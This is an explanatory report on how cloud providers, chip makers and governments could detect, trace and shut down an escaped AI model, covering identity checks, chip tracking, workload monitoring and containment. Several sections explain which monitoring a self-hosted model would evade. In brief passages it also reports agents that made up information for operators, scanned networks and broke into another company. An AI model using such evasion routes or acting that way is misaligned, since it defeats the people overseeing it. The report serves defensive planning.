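Defenders can tolerate many false alarms if checking each one takes little enough work. Suppose the provider passed its 10,000 alarms to an AI system with the error rates that Tsegai and colleagues measured for their new design. The system would dismiss nearly all the false alarms and leave about 127 alarms for people to check, nine or ten of them real. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 64 hours instead of 5,000. A small team could do that in a week, but not every day.

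That estimate uses an error rate from a test in which the attacks were noisy and easy to separate, so it is probably too optimistic for quiet activity. Accuracy also depends heavily on how the AI system is organised. In the same study, one agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132. The separate judge in the new system corrected 31 mistakes and introduced none. *CORTEX* also found that several cooperating agents raised fewer false alarms than a single agent.

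Cost may not be much of an obstacle. Tsegai and colleagues got similar results from an open-weight model with only nine billion parameters, which a small company could run on its own hardware. Using an open-weight model would also avoid the refusals that Hugging Face got from commercial models. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which worked quickly, but by then the company knew it had an intruder.

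In Tsegai and colleagues' test, too, every investigation began with an alert, so this kind of system would not investigate an intruder who triggers none. Mandiant therefore recommends *threat hunting*, in which staff regularly search their records for signs of an intruder without waiting for an alert. AI agents might make such searches cheap enough to run all the time. But the searches would face the same base-rate problem, because each one that covers a million honest accounts could flag more of them by mistake.

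## What could cloud providers, chip makers and governments monitor?

Better software can search only the records that somebody keeps. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several new kinds of records about computing power, and four are relevant to an escaped model. Their supporters mostly wanted to address other problems, such as foreign hackers, smuggled chips and rival countries' AI projects, so it isn't obvious that any would help.

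| Proposal | What somebody would record | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer (KYC) rules | Who each customer renting computing power is | The seller, which might have to report some customers to the government |
| Chip registries and location checks | Where each advanced chip is and who has it | The chip maker and the government |
| Workload classification | How a customer's machines behave, but not what they process | The data centre, and perhaps inspectors |
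| Monitoring of traffic to AI companies | Which machines contact the main AI companies' servers, and how often | Network operators and the AI companies |

### Who is renting the chips?

Know-your-customer rules come from banking and require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. If cloud providers had the same duty, renting servers would be harder than it was for the participant in the 2024 debate who got three without an identity check.

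The United States proposed such a duty on 29 January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 about malicious hacking and a later one from the Biden administration about AI. It came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal had three parts:

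- American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to keep a written programme for checking who their customers are.
- The Commerce Department could stop certain foreign people, or people in certain countries, from using American cloud services.
- Providers and resellers would have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

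The BIS announcement focused on foreign hackers who use American cloud services against American interests. The identity checks in the first part could still hinder an escaped model. The reporting duty in the third part usually wouldn't, because it applies to training a model, not running one.

The public could comment on the proposal until April 2024. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, a company with an interest in selling identity checks, says the final rule had still not been published in 2026. The post says providers would get a year to comply, so a rule published in December 2026 wouldn't fully apply until the end of 2027. It also says that by January 2026 BIS had made customer checks a condition of its export licences for advanced AI chips. If that is right, some foreign buyers of chips already face checks that people who rent chips may not face.

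#### The November 2026 rule

A different US rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using chips remotely in data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

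Data centres therefore have a new reason to find out who owns their customers. But the rule applies only to large amounts of computing, and it doesn't create a general duty to check identities. Checks under the rule wouldn't detect a small operation, and they would probably miss a large one unless the escaped model posed as a Chinese company.

The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't treat each site as a separate case. This approach would be more useful if governments also applied it to cloud customers. Nobody currently adds up the computing power each customer uses across competing providers, and doing so would make a growing escaped model much easier to detect.

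The rule also abolished most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had already decided not to enforce. That regulation had created an export-control category for AI model weights, which might have given officials a legal reason to track where some weights went.

#### Would identity checks work?

Unlike most of these proposals, KYC rules could affect an operation of any size, starting with the first server it tried to rent.

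How much this helps depends on how thorough the checks are. The models tested in *RepliBench* in April 2025 failed the identity check completely, but *RepliBench* expected later ones to do much better. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that was going through a real bureaucratic process and made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one. Nobody noticed until researchers analysed the logs. A form that only asks for a name and number would do little to stop such an agent, but a seller that checks the answers against independent records has a better chance.

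Identity checks also don't stop someone from using a hijacked account, because the real customer has already passed them. The thief who mined cryptocurrency at USAID's expense, for example, used the agency's cloud service. KYC rules would therefore mainly affect an escaped model that pays for its computing power, and might make stealing computing power more attractive.

Identity checks would also help providers clear false alarms faster. When software flags an account, someone has to work out whether the customer is misbehaving or just busy. A provider with good customer records can call and ask, and an honest start-up can usually explain a sudden jump in its use within minutes.

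### Where are the chips?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think states should know where high-end AI chips are, just as states that wanted to control nuclear weapons tracked the material needed to make them. They propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location features to the chips. Their main worry is that chips will reach terrorists and small hostile states.

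A *registry* lists who bought which chips and where the seller delivered them, while a *location check* tests whether a chip is still there.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated how ready such measures were in July 2025. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres both got the top rating, meaning there are no technological hurdles. Secure location features in the chips' hardware got the lowest, which is for ideas without a working prototype. Hendrycks and his co-authors were more optimistic about location features. They thought adding them through *firmware*, the basic software built into a device, was a fairly manageable technical problem and that enforcement would be harder.

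#### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways in which the bill, as drafted, would allow somebody to verify where a chip is:

1. Inspectors visit the data centre.
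2. The company that has the chip declares where it is.
3. The chip sends out a signal that reveals its location.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. He never got this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

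The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Party leaders needed only his approval to add the Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

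#### Nvidia's own tool

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

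EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software combines information from the servers with the time that messages take to travel. The timing method relies on a physical limit. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip's reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than about 100 km away:

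greatest possible distance = signal speed × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Delays along the way make the chip seem farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city.

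Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 1% of the 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said when it will take effect.

#### Would anyone notice an escaped model this way?

Checking the location of chips probably wouldn't reveal an escaped model, whatever its size, because a model that rents or hijacks chips doesn't move them. If it took over every GPU in a Malaysian data centre, a location check would correctly show that the chips were still in Malaysia.

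A registry might do slightly better against a model that bought its own hardware, because the purchase would create a record, but somebody would still need a reason to suspect the buyer. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from the cloud instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that governments can find. This would also push an escaped model towards cloud providers that might check its identity, so a registry and KYC rules would work better together than either would alone.

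### What are the chips doing?

A data centre operator can learn something about a customer's work without reading any of it, by measuring how much electricity the machines use, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. Workload classification is the attempt to infer from such measurements what kind of job is running.

Large training runs are fairly distinctive because thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks and constantly exchange results. Inference usually involves smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. A classifier might therefore be good at telling a huge training run from a chatbot service.

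This doesn't help much with an escaped model, because most other AI customers are also running inference. By one industry projection, inference makes up about two-thirds of all AI computing. Suppose that the same share holds for accounts, and that ten accounts in a million are being misused for inference. A perfect classifier would rule out the third of accounts that were doing training, but the provider would still have to find ten accounts among about 667,000, which is only 1.5 times the original rate.

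#### How accurate is it?

*Technical Requirements* lists workload classification among the things a data centre could do, but gives no figure for its accuracy. The paper gives its top readiness rating to monitoring and restrictions at data centres as a group, which also includes much simpler measures, such as switches that turn chips off. The rating is therefore weak evidence that classification itself is ready. Software that monitors AI jobs or analyses the code running on the chips gets the lowest rating and, according to the paper, may be easier to subvert than other methods.

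Barnett writes that there is early work on distinguishing training from inference, but that monitoring has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. The relevant test would be how well monitoring identifies small inference jobs in a real data centre, since that is where an escaped model would be. A cloud provider could infer almost nothing about this from a high score for spotting enormous training runs.

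#### Approving models instead of looking for suspicious ones

Barnett describes a stricter system for a world where someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitors could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips run only models the authorities have approved.

The second version would avoid the problem that an escaped model looks like any other customer, because defenders would only need to recognize the approved models and could investigate everything else. It is the only form of workload monitoring discussed here that might detect a single copy. It might also work on hijacked machines, because an unapproved model would stand out even if all the customer's own models were approved.

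Such a system would be very intrusive. Every company that adjusted a model for its own use might need approval for the new version, and researchers adjust models all the time. The system would also have to cover every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model. Barnett thinks finding and monitoring so many small clusters may be prohibitively difficult. He says it would be far cheaper not to train the model at all.

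He also recommends a more limited measure, in which monitors at least watch how any developer that creates a catastrophically dangerous model uses it, and whether anyone is copying the weights out. One company with a known file is much easier to watch than every small cluster in the world. But the weights may have been copied out before the monitoring started.

### Which machines are contacting AI companies?

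The practitioners Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had the most confidence in watching for connections to the companies that run frontier models. A cybersecurity director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

The idea makes sense for an agent that rents its intelligence. Such an agent works in a loop:

1. A program on the agent's machine collects the task and the results so far.
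2. It sends them over the internet to an AI company's server.
3. The server runs the model and sends back the next step.
4. The program carries out that step and starts again.

The agent may go through this loop thousands of times a day. Encryption hides the content, but a network operator can still see that the machine keeps contacting an AI company. The machine may first have to look up the company's internet address, which creates another record. The AI company can see much more, since it receives the requests and knows which account sent them.

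Even for these agents, the records are hard to interpret. So many software developers use AI models that heavy traffic to an AI company isn't suspicious in itself. Bollinger and colleagues say the traffic stands out only when its scale or timing is unusual. They rate the value of this trace as high but the feasibility of using it as medium. It might reveal a large operation, especially on machines that have no reason to use AI, but a small one would look like somebody working with a coding assistant.

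It's also unclear who would do the monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues write in their summary that it wouldn't require privileged access or regulatory powers. But they also compare it to signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and note that the companies able to see these traces aren't the ones looking for AI safety risks. Network operators and AI companies already hold some of the records, but outside researchers generally can't see them.

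#### Why it misses a model with its own weights

An escaped model doesn't need to send its questions to an AI company, because it can answer them itself. Steps 2 and 3 happen inside the machines it is running on. A thousand copies could run this way without sending any requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so this kind of monitoring would miss even a large operation entirely.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that any agent relying on a frontier model must send its reasoning through a few providers, based partly on the cybersecurity director's estimate of the hardware such a model needs. The lower figure, eight to sixteen GPUs, is too many for most households, but plenty of companies and universities have that many. The estimate is therefore good evidence that most agents will rent their models, but much weaker evidence that an escaped model would have to. The best open-weight models are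 also only about three months behind the frontier by one measure, so even agents that people run deliberately can do without the big providers.

An escaped model might use another company's model for some of its work, perhaps because that model was better at it. That company could see the requests and cut off the account. If it searches its customers' requests, it might be the first to notice the escaped model.

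### Why do so many proposals look for training?

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, by Barnett's figures, while running a trillion-parameter model takes about 13. A monitoring system built to detect training on that scale can therefore easily miss an operation that only runs a model.

Under the 2024 US proposal, cloud providers would report foreign customers who were training large models. The international regime that Barnett describes would prohibit training above a compute threshold but would not normally restrict inference on existing models. Some researchers have proposed chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. These chips could greatly slow a secret AI project, but an escaped model could still run well on them.

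Barnett deliberately concentrates on training because it is much easier to restrain, and because a model that is never trained can't escape. His regime is meant to work before any model escapes, but it would also catch some kinds of growth afterward. An escaped model that tried to train a more capable successor would need far more chips and would start to look like the projects the regime was built to find.

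One of Barnett's suggestions would fit an escaped model better, although he makes it for another reason. He worries that developers could spread a training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention, and suggests that governments might limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have. A cluster also needs enough memory to hold the weights of any model it runs, so this limit would restrict inference much more directly than a limit on the total computing used for training.

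*Technical Requirements* covers a wider range of measures, and some of them deal with what happens after training:

| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 | Likely use against an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Helps investigators find hardware, but wouldn't reveal misuse |
| Chips that can only run models | Medium | Almost none, except to slow the training of a successor |
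| Protecting the weights | Medium | Could prevent the escape |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Matters if a dangerous model is small enough to run on them |
| Models that run only on specific hardware | Low | Could make copied weights very hard to use elsewhere |

A medium rating means that the measure still needs significant work before anyone can use it in practice. The last measure would be extremely useful if it worked, because copying the weights would no longer be enough, but it is one of those without a working prototype.

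### How would investigators trace an escaped model?

An appendix on escaped systems in *Technical Requirements* distinguishes finding the hardware a system is running on from making it harder for the system to spread.

For the first job, the appendix suggests starting from an IP address. If a company records the address that a fraudulent message came from, investigators might be able to trace it to a hosting company, whose records might show which customer was using that server. Even if the customer's details were false, the hosting company could still identify the machine. Good KYC records and a chip registry would be more useful at this stage than for noticing the model initially. They could help investigators learn what else the same customer had rented, or who owned a suspicious group of chips.

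The appendix also mentions AI text detection and *watermarking*, which puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's output. These might help show that a message came from an AI system, or perhaps from a particular model, but they wouldn't show where the model was running. Much ordinary text now comes from AI, so detecting AI writing is only a first step unless the pattern is specific to the escaped model.

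An interviewee in Bollinger and colleagues' study suggested looking at what agents build instead of what they write. When AI agents set up websites and servers, they may favour certain names or cloud providers, or leave odd touches such as an emoji in a routine status check. Researchers could catalogue these habits and check new servers for them. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility and value of this approach as medium. As with AI text, many matches would come from agents that people are using for ordinary work.

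*Technical Requirements* warns that tracing an escaped system could be very difficult or impossible, particularly if the system has spread across home computers or a botnet. The paper doesn't estimate how often tracing would succeed, and there has been no confirmed escape on which to test tracing.

For the second job, the appendix proposes two measures besides identity checks, neither of which depends on monitoring. Governments could pay for a large search for security weaknesses, so that owners could fix them before an escaped model used them. They could also run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. The search would be worthwhile even if no model escaped, because it would also protect people against ordinary criminals. A publicity campaign would help only if people could tell when they were dealing with a rogue AI, and it might mostly produce reports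 about harmless chatbots. Shutting down a system that has already spread is a separate and harder problem.

### What are the objections?

The most obvious concern is privacy. KYC rules would require a student who rents a GPU for an afternoon to show identity documents, and traffic monitoring would record which homes and businesses use AI. Supporters can point out that banks have collected similar information for decades, and that workload classification doesn't require reading customers' data. *Technical Requirements* also proposes automated auditors, AI systems that would inspect AI projects without showing private information to a person, but these aren't ready yet.

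According to the paper, its measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI internationally, but controlling dangerous AI after deployment would take much more invasive measures. Limited oversight now could therefore mean less intrusion later. This is a reasonable defence of protecting weights and tracking chips. It is less convincing for the measures most likely to detect a single escaped copy, such as checking which models every small cluster runs, because those are the invasive measures that limited oversight is meant to avoid.

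A related objection is that every customer would bear the burden of checks meant for an event that nobody has yet confirmed. KYC rules would be hard to justify on present evidence if escaped models were the only reason for them. But the US government proposed its rule because of human hackers, and Congress wants location checks because of smuggling. Faisal reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. If governments adopt these measures for such reasons, using the same records to look for escaped models would add fairly little to the burden.

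Sellers in other countries are a more serious difficulty. The 2024 US proposal would have covered American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, but not independent foreign companies. The rule of November 2026 avoids this gap by applying to the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers certain American chips anywhere in the world, even inside foreign products. The United States could in principle require customer identity checks through a similar rule on chips, and a foreign data centre that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to comply.

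That would work only while a few countries control the supply. Barnett says that diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but that a large amount of untracked hardware in those states could make the whole effort unworkable. He is considering whether a country could secretly train a dangerous model. A much smaller amount of hardware would matter for an escaped model that only needs somewhere to run.

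The same is true of chips that manufacturers have already sold. Rules for new chips would cover most of the world's AI computing fairly soon if production keeps growing. *Technical Requirements* cites a 2025 forecast that the total would increase tenfold in two years. Hardware that existed in mid-2025 would then make up about a tenth of the total by mid-2027. A government worried about enormous training runs might accept that, but a tenth of the world's AI computing would still be enough to run a very large number of copies of a single model.

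Barnett therefore wants governments to start looking for existing chip stockpiles now. He expects this to be considerably harder than tracking new chips, which come from only a handful of factories. Smuggled chips may have no formal records. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He thinks that once chips have spread widely, it may be effectively impossible to gather them up.

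## Once an escaped model is found, can it be shut down?

Detection alone doesn't stop a model. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue even after tracing a suspicious network scan to their own agents, which were running on machines OpenAI owned. An escaped model may be running on hardware whose operator doesn't know it is there, and the people who detect it may have no control over that hardware.

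### Stopping one copy

If a cloud provider suspects that a customer is an escaped model running on thirteen rented chips, it can suspend the account, which stops the model within minutes. The provider doesn't have to prove that the customer is an AI, because a false identity or a stolen credit card would normally be reason enough. If the provider is wrong, an honest start-up loses its servers until the provider restores the account.

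The owner of a hijacked machine can disconnect and wipe it. But stopping a machine doesn't necessarily delete the weights, which may still be stored there or elsewhere. A stored copy is inactive and uses no chips, but the model can run again if the file is loaded onto suitable hardware. Investigators would want to examine the weights and the machine's records before anyone wiped them, because the developer could confirm from the weights whose model it was, and the records might help locate other copies.

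If an owner refuses to act or doesn't answer, somebody else needs the legal power to step in. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in September 2025 that the UK government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, Computer Weekly reported. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Governments can't use national laws to close data centres in other countries.

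### Stopping every copy

Let s be the chance that defenders find and stop any one copy, and let m be the number of copies. If the copies are independent of each other, the chance of stopping all of them is

s^m

Suppose that s is 99%, which is very optimistic. Defenders then have a 90% chance of stopping all of ten copies, a 37% chance with a hundred, and less than a 0.01% chance with a thousand. For an even chance of stopping all thousand, s would need to be about 99.93%.

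Real copies wouldn't be independent. If they all paid from the same account, one discovery might expose the whole operation, and the odds of shutting them all down would be much better than this. The odds would be worse if a few copies were in countries that refused to cooperate.

A single missed copy matters because it can multiply. If defenders stopped 99 copies out of 100 and the number of copies then doubled every week, there would be more than 100 again after seven weeks. That rate is only illustrative, since nobody knows how fast an escaped model could spread among machines whose owners were looking for it. Botnet takedowns have a similar weakness because they usually leave the infected devices to be cleaned up later.

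Defenders who find the first copy have to choose between shutting it down at once, which prevents further harm from that machine, and watching it for a few days, which might lead them to the others. Police often wait in botnet cases so that they can seize many servers on the same day. Waiting is riskier with an escaped model if it is still spreading.

Copies in data centres are easier to shut down, because data centres have known owners and a power supply that somebody can cut. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says it is unclear whether a system that has spread widely across personal computers could be shut down at all. The paper briefly suggests further research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, and using cyber weapons that reach almost everywhere, but it doesn't assess whether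 any of these would work.

Most personal computers can't run a large model at a useful speed, so a thousand copies would probably run in data centres and on company servers in many places.

### Containment, then neutralisation

Gruetzemacher has set out what governments might do once they know that a dangerous AI system is out of control, leaving detection to others. Responders would first *contain* the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They would then have to *neutralise* it so that it can't restart when services come back. A contained system can't act freely, but it may still exist and even be running.

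He sorts the containment measures into three classes. For a system that works against human control, they look roughly like this:

| Class | What responders might do | Damage from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, or at most shut down one data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or whole cloud regions, and divide or disconnect networks | Severe economic harm, and possibly a breakdown of supply chains if it lasts for days |
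| 2 | Shut down power and production on a wide scale | Catastrophic, with billions of people likely to be affected through food, water and medical care |

Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump between the first two classes. An incident too big for one data centre to handle probably involves copies in many places, so he doubts that shutting down only two or three data centres would be enough.

He suggests that responders should move up a class when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the response would. This is sensible for a flood or a power cut, but for an escaped model I would also count harm that hasn't happened yet, because a growing operation gets harder to stop. If responders waited until the model had done billions of dollars of damage, it might have spread too far to be stopped by the measures that much damage would justify.

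Class 1 measures also assume that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher says the authorities would have to check this, since a capable adversary might have spread to consumer devices or other systems that are hard to target.

#### Why switching everything back on is dangerous

If responders restore the networks before neutralising the system, the threat will remain despite the disruption the shutdown caused. Dormant copies could reactivate, and a system still running could try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

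The only nearly certain solution Gruetzemacher knows of is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival. Reconnecting everything would be especially tempting if the system had gone quiet. But responders couldn't tell whether it was gone or just inactive, so they would have much the same problem as before the incident.

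#### Capable or widespread

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes incidents by how capable the AI system is and how deeply it has established itself. Defenders have the most hope when a very capable system has only just escaped. He calls this period the *self-exfiltration window*. The system is dangerous, but it has no backups and still depends on a few computers that somebody can identify.

His description of the window as narrow holds only if the system spreads quickly. While a model stayed on one small cluster, the window would remain open, and a provider could end the incident by suspending one account, though finding the model would be difficult.

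The other extreme is a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that have copied themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent poses little threat, but there are so many that removing them all is very hard. Hjalmar Wijk had a similar scenario in mind in 2024 when he argued that escaped agents might be difficult to shut down fully even if they couldn't take over.

### Three last resorts

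*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI system that has already spread around the world and is threatening human survival. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, on its own and on a global scale. Vermeer works at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments.

**Nuclear explosions in space.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The electricity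 grid would probably suffer more, so the attack might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

**Shutting down the internet** might stop an AI system from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. But the internet has no central off switch, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. More than 1,500 exchange points connect its networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need the names at all. A shutdown would also only contain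 the system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

**Defenders could send other AI systems after it.** These could be programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power, or an AI that hunts down its copies and deletes them. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising than the other two options, partly because defenders could run their AI on whole data centres while the rogue system had to find hardware wherever it could. But nobody has built such a tool, and an AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue system might also be too free for defenders to control, leaving them with two rogue systems.

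Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), likewise urges governments to strengthen the security that protects model weights.

His pessimism applies only to the extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better whenever responders can identify specific targets. His assessment therefore gives no reason to think that a model running on thirteen chips would be hard to stop.

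### Why did officials want to know who was responsible?

RAND has also simulated a crisis of this kind with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, including seven current or former senior US officials and ten current or former government staff. The rest were analysts. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president.

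In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

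The players put attribution first because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want China's help to lock down networks before the AI could spread further.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But in every run they doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and private companies owned many of them. They also wanted a private channel to China set up in advance, and ways to strike back at the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic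 pulse weapons, which Vermeer later found unattractive.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would work. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so the players predictably kept asking for it. The organisers also started the crisis after the agents had spread, so the exercise couldn't test an early response.

Still, the concern about attribution is realistic. It took nine days to establish whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though both companies wanted to cooperate. Two rival governments might take much longer, and each might suspect the other of lying.

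Attribution matters much less for a small operation. A cloud provider can suspend a fraudulent account without knowing whether a teenager, a spy or an AI is using it. The provider would need to know only later, when deciding whether to warn others that there might be more copies of the model.

### How does size change the response?

A small operation may be hard to find, but one company can stop it cheaply. Stopping a large one takes more people and does more damage:

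| What defenders find | Response | Who has to act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on rented chips | Suspend the account | One provider | An outage for one customer |
| Copies in a few known data centres | Isolate the machines or shut down the sites | A few operators, perhaps under government orders | Outages for everyone who uses those sites |
| Copies on many owners' machines in several countries | A coordinated clean-up, perhaps with network restrictions | Many companies and governments | Possibly severe economic harm |
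| Copies almost everywhere, posing a threat to survival | No reliable response known | Nearly everyone | Catastrophic |

The last column matters because most alarms about rare events are false. A provider that suspended ten honest customers for every misused account could correct those mistakes by the end of the day, but no government could accept that error rate when disconnecting a country's networks. Defenders therefore need much stronger evidence for the more disruptive responses, and the model's operation can keep growing while they gather it.

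Early detection is valuable mainly because it keeps simpler responses available. The difficulty of shutting down an escaped model depends on the size of its operation when it is found, rather than on how long ago it escaped. A model that had run quietly on one cluster for two years might still be easy to stop, although investigators would have to search two years of records for signs of other copies. One that had spread to several countries in a week could already be beyond the reach of any single company or government.

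The case in the third row may be the hardest to deal with in practice. Suppose a few hundred copies were running scams from a dozen countries. Suspending one account wouldn't end the problem, but nobody would shut down a cloud region over some fraud. Police and companies would probably face a long clean-up with no clear end point, much like the campaigns against botnets.

Nobody has had to shut down an escaped model, so all of this evidence comes from planning documents, an exercise and experience with other kinds of crime. The planning documents aren't independent of each other. Vermeer helped to write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. The closest real test is OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026. Staff had full control of the hardware and did not have to persuade another government, but they still overlooked a running version of the research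 model for six days.
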